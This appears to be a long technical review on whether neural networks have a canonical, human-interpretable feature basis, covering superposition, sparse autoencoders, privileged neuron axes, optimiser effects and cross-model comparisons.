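# Whether neural networks have a canonical, human-interpretable feature basis

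## What a canonical feature basis would be

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. Much of their work assumes that the numbers encode one correct set of features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog's snout. In the most ambitious version of this assumption, people can understand every feature in the set, and other networks have the same features. Such a set would be a canonical, human-interpretable feature basis. Nobody has yet produced one for a large network, and it is hard even to say what would count as success,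 because the phrase combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Vectors, neurons and directions

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers the layer produces for one input. A layer with 512 neurons gives a vector with 512 entries, which one can picture as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron supplies one axis of that space, called a native axis. Most directions in the space correspond to mixtures of many neurons rather than to a single neuron.

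A basis is a set of directions such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The native axes form a basis, but so do infinitely many other sets of directions. For example, if a layer has two neurons with values 3 and 1, its activation vector in the native axes is $(3, 1)$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new axes $u_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $u_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$. In these axes the same vector has the coordinates $(2.83, -1.41)$, since $2.83\,u_1 - 1.41\,u_2$ comes to $(2, 2) + (1, -1) = (3, 1)$.

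The choice of axes matters when someone wants to attach a meaning to each coordinate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-neuron layer that stores two features, one on each neuron. Rotating that code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the two feature directions remain perpendicular and rotating back recovers everything. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic, and here the polysemanticity comes entirely from the choice of axes. In some parts of a network, one can even apply a random transformation to the activation vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, without changing what the network computes.

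### Features as directions

If single neurons are unreliable units, directions are the obvious next candidate. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space and that these directions add together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

$$f(x) = Az(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M.$$

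Here $x$ is the input and $f(x)$ its activation vector, with $d$ entries. The columns $a_1, \dots, a_M$ of the matrix $A$ are the directions, one per feature, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. Their example is a newspaper headline, "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A text might be about an enormous number of things, but this one is about only tennis, two named players, a championship match, England, a decisive victory and perhaps a few others. So $z(x)$ is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero, and $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of a few columns of $A$.

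Whether a headline is about tennis is a complicated, nonlinear function of its letters, but the hypothesis is that the network stores the answer linearly once it has computed it. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also give a reason to expect linear storage in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Most of what a network computes is weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature with a single weighted sum, while a nonlinear format would take several layers to read.

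They also remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, which they leave open. They consider three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any new chemical regularity that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may have picked up. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that different networks learn the same features, which a theory of features ought to establish.

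*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature differently, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Philosophers call a structure that represents something a vehicle. Here, "feature" refers instead to the content, which is what the vehicle represents.

### More features than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model appears to represent far more than $d$ properties. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. However, features stored this way interfere with each other, because reading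 one also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

Shi and colleagues give a very small example of why this works when features are rare. A single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ encodes two yes-or-no features. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is right whenever at most one of them is present. It fails only when both occur and cancel out. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. But the decoder has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout of $h$ captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

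Three features can fit into a plane along directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, then measuring the vector along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, just as when no features are active.

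The same arrangement shows why a set with more directions than dimensions is not, strictly, a basis. In a basis, each vector has exactly one set of strengths. Here $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged. The strengths $(1, 0, 0)$, $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1, 1)$ all describe $w_1$, as do infinitely many others. The proper term is a dictionary, which is a set of directions, usually more than there are dimensions, whose sparse sums form the activation vectors. Choosing $(1, 0, 0)$ over the alternatives requires an additional assumption about the network, that few entries are active. "Feature basis" is still used loosely for such a set, and the literature often writes "overcomplete basis".

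Researchers can observe superposition directly in small networks trained on artificial data, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network $A$ and $z$ are unknown, so researchers estimate both from activation vectors. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions at a time. Its learned units are called latents. To train an SAE, researchers run the large network on a lot of text and collect the activation vectors from one place in the network. Each vector $h$ then goes through three steps.

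The encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix and adds a constant, which yields one score for every latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as dimensions. Next comes selection. In the original design a function called a ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and a penalty during training pushes most of the others down as well; in the Top-k design, the SAE simply keeps the $k$ largest scores and discards the rest. Finally the decoder takes the direction belonging to each surviving latent, scales it by the latent's activation and adds up the results. In symbols, with $\sigma$ for the selection step,

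$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the activations and stands in for a count of active latents, which would be useless for training because a tiny change in an activation almost never changes the count. The decoder directions normally have a fixed length of one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

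The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the SAE's estimate of the directions in $A$. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this approach to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Training does not involve meanings, so a person or another model later looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and proposes a label.

The analyst chooses the number of latents and how many may be active at once. A larger $\lambda$ or a smaller $k$ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), most of the literature treats the average number of active latents as a neutral choice along this trade-off. An example from Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) shows why no such choice is obviously neutral. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with one direction for each of three colours and one for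 each of three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn exactly these directions, and it describes a blue square with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "blue circle", and needs only one active latent to describe the same shape.

Both SAEs reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty term is 2 for the first SAE and about 1.41 for the second, because the second uses one latent pointing midway between "blue" and "square" instead of two separate latents. So training pushes the SAE toward the nine compounds rather than the six features that the network has by construction. Smith describes an extreme case, credited to Leo Gao of OpenAI, in which an SAE has enough latents to give every stored vector its own. That SAE would have ideal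 sparsity and reconstruction but would explain nothing.

### Five claims in one phrase

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the coloured-shapes example and defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic. The wider assumption adds two more claims.

1. Unique: only one set fits the network, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the directions.
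2. Complete: the set leaves out nothing that the network represents.
3. Atomic: no member breaks down into simpler ones.
4. Shared: other networks trained on similar tasks have the same set.
5. Understandable: a person can say what each member stands for.

Completeness alone is easy to achieve. The native axes are complete because the neurons' values reproduce every activation vector without error, and any rotation of those axes is complete too. But in large language models, individual neurons seem to rarely represent a single clear concept.

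Uniqueness is also easy to get, in a sense. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activation vectors vary most, and it returns one answer for a given set of data, barring ties. The first ten of these directions form a unique set, but that set is badly incomplete, and each direction may well mix many properties. Peng and colleagues also stress that the answer depends heavily on the data. Any rule that always returns one result makes that result unique relative to the rule, but the result is canonical only if something about the network makes that rule the right one.

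A feature can be atomic without having any of the other desirable properties. Smith gives the example of a counter inside a network that tracks how many times some internal procedure has run. The counter might be indivisible and contribute to the network's computation, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to identify it. Another network might do the same task without a counter. The "blue square" latent is the opposite case, because it is easy to interpret but compound and dispensable.

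Whether networks agree is a separate question from whether each has a single correct dictionary or one that people can understand. The six-member and nine-member dictionaries could both fit each of two networks trained on the same coloured shapes, so the networks would agree without either having a unique dictionary. Networks could also agree on a structure that no person understands. Or each network could have one correct dictionary, with no two networks' dictionaries matching. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the hypothesis that networks arrive at the same algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, the hypothesis that their representations converge. Only strong universality would give networks a shared feature set, and Barez and colleagues judge it the less well supported of the two.

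### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

Smith distinguishes two readings of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak reading is that networks represent some or many of the features they use this way, and the strong reading is that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith also identifies the monosemanticity assumption, usually unstated, that each direction stands for a single thing people can interpret in isolation. Smith calls the combination of the strong reading and this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. It implies that a large enough catalogue of interpretable features would describe the whole computation.

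Of the five claims, the strong reading covers completeness, since it holds that a dictionary of directions can be complete, and monosemanticity is close to the claims that features are atomic and understandable. Neither covers uniqueness or other networks. Either could also be true without the other, as Smith explained in the discussion under the essay. A network might represent only interpretable features but in a format more complicated than directions, or it might use only directions, but ones that people find very hard to understand.

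The weak hypothesis is well supported. Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activation vector), steering (adding a direction to the vector to shift the model's behaviour), and SAEs. They also list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. More successes of the same sort would add little support for it, since finding many features that are directions is poor evidence that there are no other kinds, particularly when the methods search only for directions. Smith doubted the strong hypothesis from the start, arguing in part that a system can have an ability without anything inside it that represents that ability, and later wrote that the essay should have stated this doubt more confidently.

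### What the assumption would buy

The strong picture is attractive because, if true, it would give researchers a finite list of features to go through one by one. Elhage and colleagues want such a list for safety work because it would let researchers make claims about all of a model's features, including any that nobody had thought to look for. Behavioural tests cannot support such claims. They can show that a model has a capability, but failing to elicit it does not show that the model lacks it.

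A perfect list of a model's features would include one for "deceptive behaviour", because people deceive one another and a model that represents the world will represent that. Elhage and colleagues suggest trying to show that this feature takes no part in certain of the model's computations, rather than hoping to find it missing. If networks also shared the same features, findings about one model would carry over to the next, and researchers would not have to start a new list for each model.

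These benefits rest on different claims. Findings carry over from one network to another only if the networks share features. Showing that a network lacks a feature doesn't require this, but it does require a list of features that is complete, understandable and atomic. If the list is incomplete, the method may have overlooked the missing feature, and a linear probe that fails to find it is weak evidence of absence, as the two features packed into one number show. An item that nobody understands cannot be ruled harmless. And if the items aren't atomic, a search can miss a feature that is present. Somebody who searched the nine-member dictionary of coloured shapes for "blue" would find no entry, although the network represents blue.

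Whether uniqueness is desirable is more contested. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field tends to assume there is one true decomposition without defending that assumption. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and on this view researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. SAEs of different sizes yield coarser or finer latents, which is a problem only if one expects a single right answer. This view seems correct for a researcher who wants to steer a model and can use whichever dictionary works. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to certify that something is absent, because they have to know that no other, equally good description of the network would reveal it.

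## Whether individual neurons are privileged axes

Neurons are the natural first candidates for a canonical basis because they are part of the network rather than chosen by an analyst. But if one could rotate a layer's axes without changing what the network computes, the neurons would be no better than any other set of axes. Whether this is possible depends on what the network does next with the activation vector and, in language models, apparently on the training algorithm.

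### Rotations that cancel out

Suppose two layers have nothing between them but matrix multiplication. The first turns an input $x$ into the activation vector $h = W_1x$, and the second turns $h$ into the output $W_2h$. Let $Q$ be any rotation and $Q^{-1}$ the rotation that undoes it. If we replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, the output is

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x,$$

exactly as before. The activation vector is now $Qh$, so nearly every neuron has a different value on nearly every input, but the network computes the same function. Since this works for every $Q$, nothing about the function favours the original axes.

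Most layers, however, apply a nonlinear function between the two matrices, usually to each neuron separately. The ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, sends $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get about $(1.41, 0)$. ReLU leaves this vector unchanged because it has no negative entries, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. This differs from $(1, 0)$, so the two rotations no longer cancel.

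A change of axes $Q$ and its inverse cancel across a nonlinear function $\sigma$ only if $Q^{-1}\sigma(Qh) = \sigma(h)$ for every $h$. For ReLU, the only distance-preserving changes of axes that satisfy this are reorderings of the neurons. One can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The definition of uniqueness already allows both of these harmless changes.

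Elhage and colleagues use "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special, and reserve "neuron" for those axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it, and in their toy models features often don't line up.

### Whether training responds to the incentive

Activation functions normally act on the native axes, so activation vectors clustering around those axes would not prove that the activation function causes the clustering. To separate the activation function's effect from that of the axes themselves, Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) with activation functions that act along other directions.

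Bird's method takes two of the favoured directions, $b_i$ and $b_j$, and considers the plane that contains both. A cone of fixed width starts centred on $b_i$ and turns through a full circle in this plane. At each angle $\theta$, one computes the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of vectors } d \text{ with } \hat{d} \cdot R(\theta)\,b_i \ge \epsilon}{\text{number of vectors}}.$$

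Here $\hat{d}$ is the activation vector scaled to length one and $R(\theta)$ is the rotation by $\theta$ in the plane. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, the cone reaches about 26 degrees from its centre. If the vectors cluster around the favoured directions, $f$ rises and falls as the cone passes each of those directions. One then repeats the measurement for every pair of directions.

In untrained networks the fraction was very low. After training it peaked at the directions that the activation function favoured, and Bird found no clustering around the native axes when the activation function favoured other directions. No activation function came before the layer studied, so the clustering must come from the learned weights. The peaks contained around 90% of the data in some planes but almost none in many others. The networks were also tiny (24 neurons in the main example), and Bird removed other possible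 sources of special axes, so the experiment shows that activation functions can cause alignment but not how much they contribute in a large model.

Some evidence suggests that using the right axes also helps performance. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. At every layer the matching networks classified more accurately, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. However, their measure of alignment also depends on how the layer as a whole arranges the images, so a network that minimises it might lose useful information as well as changing its axes.

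Training objectives, like nonlinearities, can give a network special axes. In Matryoshka learning, the first coordinate must be useful for the task by itself, and so must the first two together, the first three, and so on. Rotating the axes would spoil this ordering. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, show that the resulting axes reflect the training objective rather than simply the directions of greatest variance. Developers can therefore train a network to have non-arbitrary coordinates, but ordinary language models have no such objective.

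### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each word or piece of a word, a transformer keeps a running activation vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector through one matrix and adds its result back through another. The layers contain blocks called MLPs, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so by the argument above MLP neurons are privileged axes. No such function acts on the residual stream itself.

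Researchers expected the coordinates of the transformer residual stream to be arbitrary because one can rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get an identical function (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*). If the axes are random relative to the features, a large feature should spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each.

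Measurements of transformers indicate that their residual coordinates are privileged axes. Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation vector should follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same vectors were randomly rotated.

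Normalisation was one suspected cause of the outliers. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the transformer rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that these gains can prevent the neighbouring weights from absorbing a rotation, as can a fixed output matrix. But when Elhage and colleagues replaced the separate gains with a single shared gain, the outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. They also ruled out rounding errors in the forward computation, because rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

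In a further experiment, researchers trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. So transformers do not need special residual axes to perform well. Something about training produces them anyway, and the most likely remaining cause was the Adam optimiser.

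### How Adam singles out coordinates

An optimiser adjusts a network's weights in steps, using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. Adam also divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of the typical size of that coordinate's gradient.

Suppose the first gradient is $(3, 1)$. Ignoring the step size and the overall minus sign, gradient descent moves along $(3, 1)$ whichever axes we use. On the first step, Adam divides each coordinate by its magnitude, which leaves only the signs, so it moves along $(1, 1)$. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates $(2.83, -1.41)$, so Adam moves along $(1, -1)$ in those axes. In the original axes, this is $(1.41, 0)$, which is 45 degrees away from $(1, 1)$.

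Adam's path depends on the choice of axes because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient to estimate its size, and rotating the gradient before squaring gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam's path, but rotating them generally does. No rotation affects the path of gradient descent or of Muon, a newer optimiser. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated attention weights. The two models in each pair stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end the matrices that determine attention were 56% apart in relative distance.

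Two groups tested Adam's effect on the residual stream directly. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured a kurtosis of 140 in a GPT-2 model trained with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp, and about 3 with SGD. When they modified Adam to keep its running estimates in rotated axes, the outlier activations disappeared with no loss of performance.

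Adam benefits from the usual parameter axes in some settings. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) finds that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameters. The 2024 version reports a 16% slowdown for GPT-2 when one rotation covers the whole model.

I take it as established that Adam makes some residual coordinates special by giving them unusually large values. This is little evidence either way about whether those coordinates mean anything.

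Kaul and colleagues note that the same coordinates are outliers for every input, and suspect that these outliers are artefacts of the optimiser and don't correspond to any feature of the text. Finding out whether coordinates respond to inputs in meaningful ways requires a different kind of test.

### Matching neurons between networks

One such test is to train two networks separately and check whether their neurons respond to the same inputs. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, did this with image classifiers, reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. The match hardly improved as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Earlier work had suggested that very wide networks end up nearly the same apart from the order of their neurons, because one could reorder one network, average its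 weights with the other's, and lose little accuracy. But averaging worked better in wider networks even without reordering, apparently because wider networks tolerate noise better.

They also tested whether a network can adapt to new axes. They took a classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. When they did this to successive layers, accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. So each network depends on its axes, but separate training runs produce different ones. Giving two networks the same frozen early layers made their later neurons match much better.

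Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more favourable conclusion about shared axes using a rotation test. In the form that later work on language models uses, the test goes as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's activations.
2. On some of the inputs, match each unit of one network to the unit of the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
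3. Keep these pairs and measure their average correlation on held-out inputs, so that matches due to chance don't count.
4. Rotate one network's axes at random, then match and measure again.

A rotation preserves every distance between activation vectors, so a comparison based only on distances cannot detect it. If the native axes are arbitrary, rotating the activations should not change an axis-sensitive similarity score between networks on average. If the networks share axes, the score should fall gradually as the rotation increases from none to fully random.

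Khosla and Williams replaced the simple matching in the second step with soft matching. Suppose networks $X$ and $Y$ have three units each, with no correlation between them, and network $Z$ has six units that include copies of all of these. If several units may share a partner or have none, $X$ and $Y$ both match $Z$ perfectly, even though they have nothing in common. Soft matching prevents this by giving each unit a fixed share to distribute. For units scaled so that $x_i \cdot y_j$ is their correlation, the score is

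$$s(X,Y) = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(x_i \cdot y_j),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the amount of unit $i$ assigned to unit $j$. These amounts cannot be negative, each unit of $X$ distributes $1/N_x$ in total, and each unit of $Y$ receives $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the sizes of the networks. Now $X$ and $Z$ score only 0.5. The soft matching distance uses the same assignments but adds up squared distances between units instead of correlations.

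In image networks, the score was highest in the native axes and fell steadily with rotation. This held for early and late layers, and for networks with different starting weights, architectures or training images. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports shared axes in sensory cortex as well.

The two results from 2023 are compatible because they use different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones, and the trained pairs usually matched less well. Khosla and Williams compared a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, which changes only the axes. Neurons in separate networks can be far from identical and still match better than random mixtures of neurons would.

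### Twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families: GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Mamba, Qwen and Pythia. The largest has about 3 billion parameters. This is a demanding test of the idea that neurons are special, because the residual stream is the part of the network where the architecture gives the least reason to expect it.

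They first used 627 sentences to compare a small Pythia model with each of the others and with a second copy trained from a different random seed. The average correlation between matched units was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Rotation lowered the correlation for all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythia copies had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for other pairs.

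Next they compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, using voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in regions that respond to language. Rotating the model's axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment (about 17%) and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other (about 27%). It fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even a selected voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

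The third comparison was with properties that people can name. Three tests used pairs of acceptable and unacceptable items, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two used people's ratings of 13,372 words. For each property, the researchers found the single unit that tracked it best.

| Property | Native minus rotated correlation | Models that favour native axes | Correlation after best rotation |
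|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Syntax | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column comes from a search for the rotation whose single axes best match the target. The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. The gap was smaller for the brain data. When de Varda and colleagues included all the language-responsive voxels, the scores for random, native and best axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random to best.

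They also trained simple linear models to predict the linguistic properties from all the units at once. In every language model, the weights were concentrated on fewer units in the native axes than in randomly rotated ones.

The advantage of the native axes seems to come mostly from training. In pairs of Pythia models of five sizes, it averaged 0.003 before training (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came late in training. Adam is a plausible cause, but de Varda and colleagues did not vary the optimiser, and the experiments that did vary it measured kurtosis rather than how well units match between networks. Correlation ignores a unit's average value and scale, so large outliers would not by themselves make units match.

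Another possibility is that residual coordinates inherit their responses from MLP neurons. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that hard tasks force certain networks towards shared axes, but their result applies where a nonlinearity acts on each unit, as in an MLP. If a residual coordinate receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it might respond much as they do. Running the rotation test on otherwise identical models trained with Adam and with SGD would help show whether Adam is needed for this.

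### How much a small effect supports

If residual axes were completely arbitrary, a random rotation would make no difference on average, so even a small consistent difference is enough to reject that view. The 12 out of 12 result is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because every model-to-model comparison involves the same Pythia model and several of the models are different sizes of one design. But the effect also appears with brain data and linguistic properties, and for every target it was positive at all four depths the researchers checked. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one comparison.

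The matching method used by De Varda and colleagues is a smaller worry. It lets several target units share one source unit, which Khosla and Williams had criticised for making large networks look similar to everything. Rotation does not change the number of units, so this bias should affect the native and rotated scores alike.

The effect is too small to give much support to treating each residual coordinate as a feature, let alone to treating the coordinates as a complete and atomic set. Two matched units with a correlation of 0.27 share about 7% of their variance, and most of that correlation remains after a random rotation.

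The best rotation isn't a canonical basis either. De Varda and colleagues found that a single rotation can serve all their linguistic tests about as well as separate rotations do. But those tests involve only 23 properties, and even the smallest models have 768 residual dimensions, more than enough to give each property its own axis. The search also used labels for those properties, and the result doesn't determine where the other axes should point.

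A neuron's axis can be privileged even when the neuron responds to many unrelated things. Suppose a layer represents 100 independent features of equal strength along 100 perpendicular directions, and that its neurons come in groups of four. Each group handles four features, and each of its neurons responds to all four with weights of 0.5 or −0.5. Every neuron is therefore polysemantic, and its correlation with each of its four features is 0.5 in size. After a random rotation, each axis mixes all 100 features, with typical weights around 0.1, and the best of the 100 axes for a given feature would usually have a correlation of only about 0.27. A rotation that undid the mixing within each group would give every feature an axis with a correlation of 1.

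In this invented layer, as in de Varda and colleagues' measurements, random axes do worst, native axes do better, and the best rotation does much better still. A second network with the same groups and weights would match it neuron for neuron, even though no neuron in either network represents a single thing. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not evidence that the axes are arbitrary. Evidence that the axes are special also gives no reason to expect one concept per neuron.

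The case for studying individual neurons is stronger inside MLPs, where the nonlinearity prevents the activations from being rotated freely without changing what the network computes. De Varda and colleagues cite recent work in which circuits traced through MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. However, a privileged axis may still represent several features, and separating them requires a criterion other than the network's own coordinates.

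## How far sparse autoencoders agree with one another

Sparsity is one such criterion, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual way of applying it. The analyst chooses how many latents an SAE has, and its initial weights are random. If the latents reflect the network's own features, neither should matter much. A larger SAE should learn the same latents as a smaller one, perhaps with some that the smaller one missed, and a second SAE of the same size should learn the same latents in a different order. Disagreement suggests that some latents come from the method, but agreement is weaker evidence that they come from the network, because a method can produce the same artefact every time.

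Most comparisons use the cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. A common threshold for calling two latents the same is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. That threshold is much higher than the similarity expected by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained SAEs on a 512-dimensional model of chemical structures and found that even the nearest match for a random direction had a similarity of about 0.16.

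### Moving latents between SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them using a method called SAE stitching. They take a latent from a larger SAE, add its contribution to the output of a smaller one, and measure the reconstruction error. They call the latent novel if the error falls, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the smaller SAE already had the information and the sum now includes it twice.

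Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 mostly reduced the error when added, and those above 0.7 mostly increased it. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity was above the threshold, which produced small groups containing latents from both SAEs, and then swapped each group as a unit. By adding the novel latents and swapping the groups, they turned the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one step by step, and continued in the same way up to 12,288 latents.

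Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 have no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smallest SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

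So the small SAEs miss some features entirely, as well as describing others too coarsely. The larger ones may also be incomplete, since reconstruction error was still falling between the two largest, from 1.21 to 1.14. A complete dictionary may still exist, but we can't tell from these results how large it would have to be.

### Splitting and absorption

Reconstruction latents pose a different problem because they re-encode information that the smaller SAE already captured. The best-known case is feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported a latent for base64, a scheme that writes binary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

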